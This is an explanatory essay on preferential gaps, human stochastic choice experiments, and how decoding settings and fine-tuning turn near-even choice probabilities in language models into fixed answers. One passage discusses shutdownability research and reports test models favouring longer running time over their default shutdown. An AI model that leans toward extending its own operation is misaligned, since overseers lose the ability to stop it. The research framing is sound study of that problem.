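# How greedy decoding and mode collapse turn near-ties in imitated human choices into strict rankings

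## Preferential gaps and how a language model makes a choice

A preferential gap is a lack of preference between two options that persists when one of them gets slightly better or slightly worse. The philosopher Joseph Raz described a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem equally good either. If they were equally good, any small improvement to the legal career, such as a slightly higher salary, would make it the better choice, and it does not seem to. Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh, who retell the case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, note that later examples often take the same form.

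People have to choose anyway, and when many of them face such a pair, their choices may split almost evenly. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and they can learn this split as a pair of probabilities. But a user sees only a single answer. Depending on how the software picks that answer, and on any later training, a 52 to 48 split can produce the same answer every time. Someone who sees only the answers would then think the model has a firm preference.

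### Preference, indifference and the small-improvement test

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) uses "preference" in a behavioural sense, which is narrower than the everyday one that can refer to a feeling or a judgement about what is better. This sense comes from revealed preference theory, the tradition in economics that infers people's preferences from their choices. According to *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, which reports experiments on Thornley's ideas, an agent prefers A to B if and only if it would choose A deterministically (every time) in a choice between the two. It lacks a preference if and only if it would choose stochastically (sometimes A and sometimes B). Not everyone accepts that choices alone determine what an agent prefers, but an experimenter can at least test for preferences in this sense.

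Indifference is a lack of preference that any improvement or worsening of either option would break. Someone choosing between two envelopes with thirty dollars in each is indifferent between them, because adding a dollar to one would make them choose it. A preferential gap is a lack of preference that survives some slight improvement or worsening of an option. A slight improvement is called a sweetening, and a slight worsening is called a souring. If A is the legal career, A+ is the same career with a little more pay and A- is the same career with a little less.

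To tell indifference from a preferential gap, an experimenter can offer three choices:

| Choice offered | Agent indifferent between A and B | Agent with a preferential gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | sometimes A, sometimes B | sometimes A, sometimes B |
| A+ or A | always A+ | always A+ |
| A+ or B | always A+ | sometimes A+, sometimes B |

Only the last row separates the two agents. A record of choices between A and B, however long, cannot do it.

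Philosophers usually apply this test to the value of the options rather than to behaviour. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, named it the Small-Improvement Argument. Her example compares a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher, with the details chosen so that neither is better. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary improves the legal career but does not seem to make it better than the philosophical one. If that is right, the two careers were not equally good before the raise.

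The improvement has to be small, since a large enough raise would make the legal career better and a large enough pay cut would make it worse. Chang uses this to give a more abstract version of the argument. Suppose that one dollar can never change a career from worse than a very different career to better than it. Then at some salary, law is neither better nor worse than philosophy. The two can't be exactly equal at that salary either. If they were, fifty cents more would make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a one-dollar difference would change law from worse to better, contrary to the assumption.

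One objection is that the person choosing may not know which career is better. Chang replies with the case of a drinker who finds that a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse to her than a cup of jasmine tea. A slightly more fragrant cup of the jasmine would taste better than the original tea, but not better than the coffee. She has tasted the drinks, so it is hard to see what fact she could be missing. The reply is less convincing for careers, because people can be wrong about how a life would turn out, though Chang argues that careful deliberation can give positive evidence that neither option is better. Gustafsson (2013) appeals instead to vagueness, arguing that the small-improvement argument fails because some of its comparisons might be indeterminate, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

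Both objections are about the value of the options, so they have less force against the behavioural definition. On that definition, a person who sometimes picks law and sometimes philosophy, and keeps doing so after the raise, has a preferential gap, whether the cause is ignorance, vagueness or something else.

### Completeness and transitivity

Standard economic theory rules out preferential gaps because it assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Rationality*, a chapter of online notes on behavioural economics, gives the example of an agent who may prefer an apple to a banana, prefer the banana, or be indifferent between them, but is never undecided.

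The theory also assumes transitivity. An agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, must like A at least as much as C. The usual argument for this condition is that people who violate it can lose money. *Rationality* describes a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with C and $20, this person pays a dollar to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. They now hold C again, with $17, and the trades can start over. Complete and transitive preferences form a single ranking from best to worst, with ties only where the agent is indifferent.

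The two conditions explain why the last row of the table matters. If an agent prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between A and B, transitivity requires it to prefer A+ to B. If it doesn't prefer A+ to B, it is not indifferent between A and B, and since it prefers neither of them, completeness fails. This argument depends on transitivity, so someone who wants to keep completeness could give up transitivity instead.

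Several writers have preferred to give up completeness, the assumption that any two alternatives are comparable. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the economist Robert Aumann built a theory parallel to the standard one of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, but without this assumption. He thought it was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, doubtful even as a standard of rationality. For example, a person might prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, and reverse that preference when the odds are 25 to 75. Aumann thought they could decline to name the exact odds at which they would switch without being irrational. In his theory, one can still assign numbers to options so that a preferred option always has the higher number, but an option can also have a higher number than another without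 the agent preferring it.

In work on value from 1986, Raz calls two options incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang agrees that one option can be neither better than, worse than nor equal to another, but holds that the two may still be comparable by a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". She also concludes that a person can have attitudes towards a choice other than preferring one option, preferring the other or being indifferent. The small-improvement argument began as an argument about preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, well before Raz applied it to value.

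Incomplete preferences may themselves leave an agent worse off. An agent with a preferential gap between A+ and B, and another between B and A, might swap A+ for B and later swap B for A. It would end up with A, although it prefers A+ and could have kept it. John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that preferential gaps lead agents into strictly dominated strategies, meaning strategies that do worse than some available alternative in every case. Sami Petersen offers theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* to show that this is false. An agent can avoid the loss in the example without completing its preferences if it remembers the options it has given up and refuses any swap that would leave it with something worse than one of them.

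### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. If a question asks for a single letter, A or B, the choice depends on the probabilities of those two tokens at one position. Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, so the choice depends on many tokens, and the probability of answering A is the probability that the whole process ends in A.

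The simplest way to pick a token is sampling, a random draw in which each token's chance equals the probability the model gives it. A model that gives A a probability of 0.52 and B a probability of 0.48 will answer A about 52 times in 100. Lowering a setting called temperature tilts the draw towards the likelier tokens. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it gives A on all 100 runs whether the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48 or 0.99 and 0.01.

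The probabilities come from training, which usually has at least two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text, which makes it a predictor of human writing. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, more selective set of material to turn it into an assistant. This material may be example answers, scores for the model's own answers, or records of which of two answers a human rater chose.

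Pretraining favours a model whose probabilities match how often things occur in the text. Much fine-tuning favours answers that score well and gives no credit for keeping two good answers equally likely. Direct preference optimisation is a common way to fine-tune a model on raters' choices between pairs of answers. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the formula this method minimises tends to produce near-deterministic models.

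Experimenters who can see a model's probabilities do not have to estimate them from repeated answers. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the researchers read off the probability that two small open models gave to each labelled option. The prompts described a task and let the model either keep its default shutdown time or request more running time. Before any special training, Qwen3-8B gave the longer run an average probability of 0.995, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave it 0.789. With sampling, Llama would have chosen the shorter run about one time in five. With greedy decoding, it would never have chosen the shorter run on prompts where the longer run was the most likely option.

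### From an even split to a fixed answer

A model could therefore lose a preferential gap in human choices if people split over some pairs of options, the model learns that split by imitating them, and something later removes it.

The psychologist Amos Tversky observed in 1969 that people who face the same pair of options repeatedly often choose one on some occasions and the other on the rest, even when their tastes have not changed systematically (quoted in Cailloux and Destercke, 2017, *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*). An option's choice probability is the share of occasions on which a person, a population or a model picks it from a pair. A pair is a near-tie when both choice probabilities are close to one half.

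How we interpret a near-tie depends on what we assume. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), on how machines can learn what people want, assumes at a minimum that people choose what they prefer more often than not. If we also assume that preferences are complete, a 52 per cent chance of choosing A over B is evidence of a preference for A. On the behavioural definition, however, an agent that chooses A 52 per cent of the time has no preference between the two.

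A model that imitates human choices does best when its probabilities match how often people made each choice. Suppose that half of the people in the training data chose law and half chose music. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what came next. A model that gives law and music 0.5 each has an average penalty of 0.69. One that gives law 0.9 and music 0.1 has a penalty of 0.11 when the answer is law and 2.30 when it is music, for an average of 1.20, so training pushes it back towards one half. The split that a model learns from real text may differ from the one a survey would find, because few people record their choices in a standard form and some groups write far more than others.

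A near-tie between answers can disappear in decoding or in fine-tuning. Greedy decoding hides the less likely answer but leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a researcher can still recover the near-tie by reading them. Fine-tuning can change the probabilities themselves. Sharpening is any change that moves probability from less likely outputs to more likely ones, and mode collapse is sharpening in training so strong that one of several acceptable outputs ends up with nearly all the probability. Greedy decoding and mode collapse may look the same from the outside, because in both cases the model gives one answer every time.

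This matters most to people who want AI systems to have preferential gaps. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of action in which shutdown comes after the same amount of time. The agent would have a preferential gap between any two courses with different shutdown times, and so no reason to resist shutdown. But an agent that gave the course with the later shutdown a probability of 0.51 would choose it every time under greedy decoding, and on Thornley's definition that is a preference for running longer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem reduce performance too much.

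## What an even split in human choices records

When people split evenly between two options, all of them may be undecided, or half may firmly want one option and half the other. To find out which, an experimenter has to offer the same person the same pair more than once. Economists have often done this with lotteries, gambles with known prizes and odds.

### The same person and the same pair

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, gave 80 undergraduates in Los Angeles a long series of choices between two lotteries. Each lottery paid tokens according to the roll of a four-sided die, and twenty tokens were worth a dollar. In some questions one lottery was clearly better, but in the four questions the researchers called hard, neither was. In one hard question, the first lottery paid 38 tokens on three faces and 77 on the fourth, and the second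 paid 16 tokens on two faces and 94 on the other two. The second lottery pays about seven tokens more on average but is much riskier.

In the first part of the session, students answered each question several times, with other questions in between, without knowing beforehand that it would repeat. In a later part, they answered seven of the ten questions three times in a row, and were told in advance that they would. Only one round, drawn at random from the two parts, counted for payment, so students could not spread their risk by collecting winnings from several lotteries.

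When the repetitions were far apart, 90 per cent of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once, and 71 per cent did so even when the repetitions came in a row. Nearly all of this switching happened on the hard questions. With the repetitions far apart, only 3 per cent of students ever switched on the questions the researchers had classed as easy.

There are at least three possible explanations. People may have tastes that drift from one moment to the next, make mistakes, or vary their answers on purpose. The repetitions in a row help to separate these explanations, because tastes are unlikely to change within seconds and a person who has just thought about a question has little reason to think about it again. In the later part of the session, students typically took seven seconds over a hard question the first time and two seconds over each repeat, which is about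 how long they needed to move the mouse. They do not seem to have reconsidered it, yet many of them changed their answer. About 61 per cent of the students switched in both parts of the session. Another 23 per cent switched only when the repetitions were far apart, which drifting tastes or mistakes could explain.

At the end, the students explained in their own words why they had switched. Two assistants sorted the explanations and agreed on how to classify 52 of the students who had switched during the repetitions in a row. Of these, 41 (79 per cent) had switched deliberately, six had changed their minds, and only one was indifferent. Most of the deliberate switchers mentioned hedging, diversification or the riskiness of the options.

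People may invent such reasons afterwards, but the experiment also tested whether students would pay for a coin flip, which someone who is merely indifferent has no reason to do. On one of the spaced repetitions of each question, a student could give up a token to have the computer flip a coin between the two lotteries. About 29 per cent of the students did this at least once, again mostly on hard questions.

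The behaviour also occurs in choices that don't involve gambles. In short follow-up experiments, 34 per cent of participants switched between two schedules of payments over time, and 42 per cent switched between two ways of dividing money among three people. In *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) also describe evidence from a clearinghouse for German university admissions, which asked applicants to submit several rankings of universities at the same time. Only one ranking, chosen at random, would count, and 14 per cent of applicants submitted rankings that contradicted each other. Agranov and Ortoleva accept that changing tastes and mistakes cause some of the observed switching.

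A person who deliberately switches between options may still be able to rank them. Suppose someone is unsure how cautious to be, and judges every lottery by the most pessimistic of several valuations. One lottery may look bad on a cautious valuation and another on a bolder one, while a coin flip between the two looks tolerable on both. This person can have a complete ranking of lotteries, with the coin flip above either lottery. They would choose stochastically between the two lotteries, so they lack a preference between them on Thornley's behavioural definition, but they choose this way because they prefer to mix.

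### Improvements that do not settle the choice

Repeated choices show that individuals switch between options, but a preferential gap also requires that they still prefer neither option after one is slightly improved. Agranov and Ortoleva came close to testing this in *Ranges of Randomization*. Their participants compared a sure amount of money, which rose from row to row, with a lottery that had equal chances of paying $20 or nothing. In each row, they could take either option or set the odds at which the computer would give them one or the other.

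On standard theory, someone who is indifferent between the lottery and $8 should take any sure amount above $8, so a person should mix in at most one row. Of the 148 students in the analysis, 72 per cent mixed in more than one row. On average, these students mixed for every sure amount from $5.30 to $11.90. Raising the amount from $7 to $8 did not settle their choice, even though $8 is obviously better than $7.

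They did shift the odds towards the sure amount as it grew. Sweetening an option can therefore make people more likely to choose it without making the choice certain, and a person who mixes over a wide range sets near-even odds in only part of it. When the researchers counted only the rows in which both options had at least a 40 per cent chance, the average range was $2.70 wide. The paper discusses incomplete preferences as one explanation, alongside a preference for mixtures and a wish to avoid regret.

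Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, used a similar design with two urns of coloured balls. Participants won €15 if the ball drawn was their chosen colour. One urn held red and black balls in unknown proportions. The other had a known mix, which changed by five balls from each row to the next across 21 rows. In every row, participants could pick an urn or tick a middle option, "I am indifferent between the two urns", which left the choice to a fair random device. A person with a single estimate of the unknown urn should tick the middle option at most once, because five more winning balls would break the tie. Yet 48 per cent of the 35 participants in the analysis ticked it more than once. The sample was small, partly because the researchers excluded 20 people who had made plainly inferior choices in the first or last row.

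Cettolin and Riedl then replaced the unknown urn with a certain €7.50, and 90 per cent of a new group ticked the middle option at most once. They concluded that careless answers could not explain the first result. The low rate in the new group is hard to reconcile with *Ranges of Randomization*, where most students mixed between a lottery and sure amounts over a wide range. The wording may partly explain the difference, since Cettolin and Riedl asked people to declare themselves indifferent and the other experiment asked them to set odds. In another experiment that Agranov and Ortoleva review, an option labelled "I am not sure what to choose" also led to a random draw, and participants used it less than 10 per cent of the time.

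The published version of the urn study, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), reached a more cautious conclusion. It added a task to distinguish people who could not rank the urns from people who liked to randomise. Among participants with the unusual pattern, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they preferred to randomise, and the rest fitted both accounts. Only about half of all participants showed the pattern, so incomplete preferences were the better explanation for roughly a quarter of the whole sample.

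### Telling indecision from indifference

Eliaz and Ok argued in *Indifference or indecisiveness?* (2006) that a person's choices can reveal indecision as well as preference. In their account, if a person is indifferent between two options, the two should be interchangeable in every other comparison. Someone who always chooses one of them over some third option, but does not always choose the other over it, is undecided between the two.

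Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, apply this test to choice probabilities. In one of their examples, a person chooses x over y half the time and x over z half the time, but always chooses y over z. If both even splits came from indifference, y and z would have to be equally good, but the person clearly prefers y. Indecision about x explains all three choices. The small-improvement test has the same structure, with y as the better-paid legal career, z as the original legal career and x as music. But y can be any option the person reliably prefers to z, so a researcher can look for gaps in existing choice data without having to create improved versions of the options.

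This method depends only on whether a person ever chooses an option, not on how often. Someone who picks x over y 99 times in 100 counts as having no preference, although Ok and Tserenjigmid think it more plausible that the one exception is a mistake or a change of mood. If a person chooses every option at least occasionally, the data is always consistent with indifference among all of them. Answers sampled from a language model have the same problem, because the model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability. A researcher would have to decide how rare an answer must be before it counts as never chosen.

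A more direct method is to ask people. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, had 639 people online compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Participants could rank one gamble above the other, rank them "exactly the same", or say they did not know. The researchers estimated each person's tastes from the rankings, and any payment for this part of the study depended on that estimate. They left pairs with a "don't know" answer out of the estimate, so participants had some reason to give that answer when it was true.

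Participants said they did not know in only about 3 per cent of comparisons, though 39 per cent of them said so at least once. They seemed to understand the difference between "don't know" and "exactly the same". When they compared a gamble with itself, 93 per cent ranked the two exactly the same and fewer than 1 per cent said they did not know. When the gambles were different, "don't know" was more common if the payoffs were far apart, and "exactly the same" was more common if they were close.

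The 3 per cent figure comes from simple gambles, and it would probably be higher for harder choices. In an extra treatment, the researchers hid one payoff in each of two gambles, and 36 per cent of participants said they did not know. People choosing between careers also lack a lot of information.

Each participant also faced the same pairs in a version that required a choice. Where they had stated a strict preference in the other version, they chose the opposite gamble 14 per cent of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal incomplete preferences that people do not notice in themselves. They support this with their finding that reversals were most common on the questions where other participants said they did not know. But people may also make more mistakes on hard questions, so the same pattern could arise without incomplete preferences.

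Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, found signs that exact indifference is fairly common among consumer goods. He let 138 people choose as many items as they liked from menus of gift cards, all worth £20. When offered two cards, they chose both 16 per cent of the time. Among the 100 people whose choices came close to fitting a single ranking with ties, 83 per cent had at least one tie. However, a person who cannot compare two gift cards may also choose both, and the design assumes that people can compare them all.

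### Why prediction training copies the split

The law and music example, in which training pushed the model back towards one half, follows a general rule. Suppose that a share p of the recorded choices between A and B went to A, and that a model gives A the probability q. The average penalty, with natural logarithms, is

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The slope of this function is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). It is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the penalty is lowest at q = p. The formula includes the share of people who chose A but not their reasons.

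The penalty is almost flat near its minimum. If people split exactly evenly and the model gives A a probability of 0.52, its average penalty is only 0.0008 above the lowest possible value. At 0.55, the excess is only 0.005. Training therefore does little to correct a small lean, which may come from chance in the data. In 100 choices by people who are equally likely to pick either option, a 52 to 48 result is ordinary. A 52 per cent share would be two standard errors from one half only with about 2,500 independent choices.

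A near-tie can also mean that the training data contain too little information about the pair. Suppose the data leave it equally likely that 90 per cent or 10 per cent of people choose A. The probability with the lowest expected penalty is again one half, although people are far from evenly split in either case.

Centaur is the best-known attempt to train a language model on human choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models, which psychologists build for particular kinds of task. This is good evidence that a language model can learn the statistics of human choices, but weaker evidence about near-ties, because the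 main score is an average of the same logarithmic penalty. A model could be five percentage points off on every evenly split pair, and its penalty on those choices would rise by an average of only 0.005.

### Three populations with the same split

Three large populations could all split 50 to 50 between A and B for different reasons. In the undecided population, everyone has a preferential gap and chooses either option with equal probability. In the divided population, half strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B. In the indifferent population, everyone finds A and B exactly equal and picks at random. An experimenter could ask everyone twice, and then replace A with a slightly better version, A+. The improvement is small enough to leave the gaps in place.

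| Population | Share choosing A over B | People who switch when asked twice | Share choosing A+ over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Divided | 50% | none | 50% |
| Indifferent | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The sweetening changes the choices of only the indifferent population. The undecided stay undecided, and in the divided population the people who strongly prefer B still choose it. Pooled data, which record only how many people chose each option, cannot separate the undecided from the divided, even if the data include sweetened options. Separating them requires repeated choices by the same person. An experimenter also needs the sweetening test, because undecided and indifferent people switch equally often when they repeat a choice.

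Real groups probably contain both people who waver between two options and people who consistently choose one. Agranov and Ortoleva designed their hard questions using a pilot experiment, in which choices on similar questions split almost evenly. If every student had chosen at even odds, independently each time, 75 per cent would have switched at least once in three tries. When the repetitions were far apart, between 39 and 51 per cent switched on each hard question. Some students therefore leaned towards one lottery or chose it every time, which could not have been inferred from the even split in the pilot.

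Most of the text that language models learn from is closer to pooled data from many people than to repeated choices by one person. One person writes about choosing law and another about choosing music, and few writers face the same choice again under the same conditions. If the choices split evenly, a model trained on this text would give law and music a probability of one half each, whether the writers were undecided, divided or indifferent.

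A model could learn more from records that follow one person through many choices, as Centaur's training data do. Someone from the divided population who has chosen A once will almost certainly choose it again, while someone from the undecided population still has an even chance of choosing either option. A researcher could therefore put a person's earlier answer in the prompt and see whether the model's near-tie disappears. If it does, the model has probably learned that people disagree with one another. If it remains, the researcher would still have to improve one option slightly to rule out indifference. Without such tests, a learned near-tie is only weak evidence that the model has inherited a preferential gap, even before decoding turns its probabilities into an answer.

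## A near-tie under temperature and greedy decoding

Suppose a language model answers a question about careers with a single word. It gives "music" a probability of 0.52 and "law" a probability of 0.48. The decoder, the software that turns these probabilities into text, determines whether users ever see "law".

### What temperature does to a 52 to 48 split

A language model first computes a score, or logit, for every token. The decoder divides each score by the temperature, T, and then converts the results into probabilities. In the formula from *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), a token i with the score y_i gets the probability

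exp(y_i / T) / Σ_j exp(y_j / T),

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. At T = 1, these are the model's own probabilities.

With two options, the sum cancels when we divide one probability by the other, so only the difference between the two scores matters. If p is the likelier option's share at T = 1, its odds at temperature T are

odds = (p / (1 − p))^(1/T),

and its share is odds / (1 + odds). The odds of music over law start at 0.52/0.48, or about 1.083. At a temperature of 0.1, the decoder raises this number to the tenth power, which gives odds of about 2.23 and a share of 69 per cent. The table shows what happens to this pair and to three others.

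| Temperature | Almost exact tie | 52 to 48 | 60 to 40 | 90 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.7 | 50.1% | 52.9% | 64.1% | 95.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.0% | 69.0% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 59.9% | 99.97% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Greedy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A moderately low temperature hardly affects a near-tie. The temperature would have to fall to about 0.017 for music to be chosen 99 per cent of the time. Greedy decoding is the limit as the temperature approaches zero.

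Many decoders also use top-p truncation, which removes unlikely tokens before the random draw. Columbia University's *Lec 10*, a set of lecture notes on generating text, explains that the decoder sorts the tokens from most to least likely, keeps the fewest top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, and draws from those. With a threshold of 0.95, both careers stay in, because music alone reaches only 0.52. The decoder would remove law only if the threshold were 0.52 or lower.

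Temperature and truncation can together remove an option that neither would remove alone. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p threshold of 0.95 in its sampling experiments. If the decoder applies the temperature first, a 90 to 10 split becomes 95.8 to 4.2, and truncation then deletes the weaker option. With these settings, the weaker of two options is deleted whenever it starts below about 11 per cent. With the same top-p threshold, the 52 to 48 pair would lose its weaker option only at temperatures below about 0.027.

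Sampling can also produce the same answer every time, regardless of the probabilities, if every run uses the same random seed. Computers draw samples with a pseudorandom number generator, and researchers often start it from a fixed seed so that others can repeat their results. In principle, a hundred runs with the same seed repeat a single draw a hundred times, so an experimenter who wants to estimate a choice probability has to change the seed between runs.

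### A ladder of small improvements

The small-improvement test requires a record of both answers, and greedy decoding provides only one. Suppose an experimenter raises the lawyer's salary in steps of $1,000, and the model always picks a better-paid legal career over a worse-paid one. The four versions of the legal career have probabilities of 0.48, 0.49, 0.505 and 0.52 of being chosen over music.

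| Legal career offered against music | Chosen at T = 1 | Chosen at T = 0.1 | Chosen at T = 0.01 | Chosen under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original salary | 48% | 31% | 0.03% | never |
| $1,000 more | 49% | 40% | 1.8% | never |
| $2,000 more | 50.5% | 55% | 88% | always |
| $3,000 more | 52% | 69% | 99.97% | always |

At a temperature of 1, the model sometimes chooses music and sometimes law in every row, but it always takes the extra $3,000 when choosing between two legal careers. On the behavioural definition, this is a preferential gap. Under greedy decoding, the model always chooses music in the first two rows and law in the last two. The experimenter would conclude that it prefers music to the original legal career, and that a raise of between $1,000 and $2,000 makes up the difference. By trying smaller raises, they could narrow the switch down to a single dollar, and the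 model would appear to put an exact price on music.

Chang assumes that a single dollar cannot reverse a comparison between two very different careers. A greedy decoder violates the behavioural counterpart of this assumption because it always picks the more probable option. Whenever the probability of choosing a career rises gradually past one half as its salary increases, some one-dollar raise reverses the decoder's choice. People's choice probabilities seem to rise gradually, as the students' odds did in *Ranges of Randomization*. A model that learned those odds perfectly would show a single switching point under greedy decoding instead of a range.

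Greedy decoding is useful to an experimenter who only wants to know which option is ahead. With a 52 to 48 split, a single greedy answer shows the leader, while finding it by sampling would take thousands of answers.

### From pairwise leans to a ranking

When the model must answer with one of two tokens, greedy decoding picks the more probable one. Its choices therefore follow the majority relation, which ranks A over B whenever the probability of choosing A over B exceeds one half. Unless some options are exactly tied, this relation ranks every pair, so the choices are complete even if the people the model imitates were undecided. The model's choices may still violate transitivity.

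*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) sets out weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that determines whether majority choices form a consistent ranking. If A is chosen over B with probability at least one half, and B over C with probability at least one half, then A must be chosen over C with probability at least one half. When this holds for all the options, each can be given a number so that the option with the higher number in any pair is the majority choice. When it fails and there are no exact ties, the majority choices contain a cycle.

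In the classic example, the Condorcet cycle, one person ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people choose A over B, two choose B over C, and two choose C over A, so the majority's choices form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent.

Near-ties can form a cycle in the same way. In one such population, 44 per cent of people rank the options A, B, C, another 44 per cent rank them C, B, A, and the remaining 12 per cent divide equally among the three rankings in Condorcet's example. The two large groups cancel out on every pair. In the small group, two-thirds choose A over B, two-thirds choose B over C and two-thirds choose C over A, so each of these choices wins by 52 to 48 overall. A greedily decoded model that had learned these splits would make all three majority choices every time. It could also lose money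 through repeated swaps, provided the fee for each swap was too small to reverse a 52 to 48 lean.

If the decoder samples from the same probabilities, the answers are compatible with orderly preferences. Song and colleagues also describe a mixture model, in which an agent draws a complete ranking at random each time and chooses according to it. Writing P(AB) for the probability of choosing A over B, three options fit this model if

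P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1

however we label them. In the example, the sum is 0.52 + 0.52 − 0.48, or 0.56. Any three choice probabilities between one third and two thirds satisfy the condition, so three near-ties always fit a population in which everyone has a complete and transitive ranking.

Cycles could also arise by accident. Suppose people split exactly evenly on all three pairs, and chance variation in the training data gives the model a slight lean on each pair, independently and with equal odds in either direction. Two of the eight possible combinations of leans are cycles, so greedy decoding would have a one-in-four chance of producing a cycle. The chance of at least one cycle rises to 62.5 per cent with four options and 88 per cent with five. Real leans are probably not independent, however. If the model favours "music" because the word is common in the training text, all of music's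 comparisons shift in its favour, which makes cycles rarer.

Song and colleagues tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models for intransitive choices, using five sets of five gambles from experiments on people. One set ran from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. They limited each answer to a single token and presented every pair in both orders and six formats, with ten random seeds, for 60,000 choices in all. They found substantial evidence that choices violated transitivity in only 11 instances, all in versions that Meta had fine-tuned for chat or for following instructions.

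This is reasonable evidence against large, stable cycles in these models, but almost none against cycles of near-ties. Each share came from only 20 answers, so the standard error near an even split is about 11 percentage points, and a cycle of 52 to 48 splits would have gone unnoticed. The small sample might also help explain why only fine-tuned models showed violations. If fine-tuning strengthens the preferences in an existing cycle, 20 answers are more likely to reveal it.

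### When an answer takes more than one token

Greedy decoding may not pick the majority answer when the model writes in free text. Suppose the model would favour music in 55 per cent of sampled answers and law in 45 per cent. Answers favouring music begin in one of two ways, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25, while answers favouring law all begin the same way, with a probability of 0.45. Greedy decoding takes the most probable opening, so the model recommends law every time, although law is the less probable answer.

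Lowering the temperature has the same effect, but gradually. At 0.7, law's share rises from 45 to 50.2 per cent, because the decoder shifts probability from the other two openings to the most likely one. The same temperature moved the single-word pair by less than one percentage point.

Searching for the most probable complete text would not solve the problem. If each opening leads to one fixed sentence, the sentence in favour of law is still the most probable text. The Columbia University notes explain that an exact search is also impractical, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. To find the majority answer, an experimenter has to add up the probabilities of all the texts that express each answer, or sample many texts and count the answers.

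Models that write out their reasoning make this harder to see, because the final answer may follow almost inevitably from what comes before it. The probability of "music" is then a sum over every reasoning text r that the model could write:

P(music) = Σ_r P(r) × P(music | r).

Suppose that the reasoning favours music in 52 per cent of runs and law in 48 per cent, and that the final answer matches the reasoning 99 times in 100. The overall probability of music is 0.52 × 0.99 + 0.48 × 0.01, which is just under 0.52. But a researcher who reads the probabilities at the final word will see 0.99 for music in some runs and 0.01 in others, never a near-tie. The random choice happened earlier in the text, possibly at a word with no obvious connection to careers.

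If the decoder is greedy only at the final word, the 52 to 48 split remains. If it is greedy throughout, it follows one line of reasoning to one answer, which may not be the majority answer. Self-consistency, which samples several lines of reasoning and takes the most common final answer, approximates the majority relation more closely, but it needs many samples to remove the variation in a near-tie. If each line of reasoning has a 52 per cent chance of ending in music, a vote among 101 of them goes to music about two times in three.

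Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that a single deterministic answer hides the distribution a model has learned. They recommend "distributional reproducibility", under which repeated sampling should give stable frequencies, though individual answers may differ. This is the more useful standard for research on preferential gaps, because that research uses the frequencies as evidence.

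### Why answers can still vary at temperature zero

In practice, greedy decoding does not always produce the same text from the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes most of the variation on commercial servers to changes in how many requests they are processing.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. If a computer keeps only three digits, 1230 plus 23.4 becomes 1250. Because of this rounding, the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up its sums. The token scores for a user's request can therefore change slightly depending on how busy the server is. The change is usually too small to matter, but it can reverse the order of two tokens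 that are almost tied.

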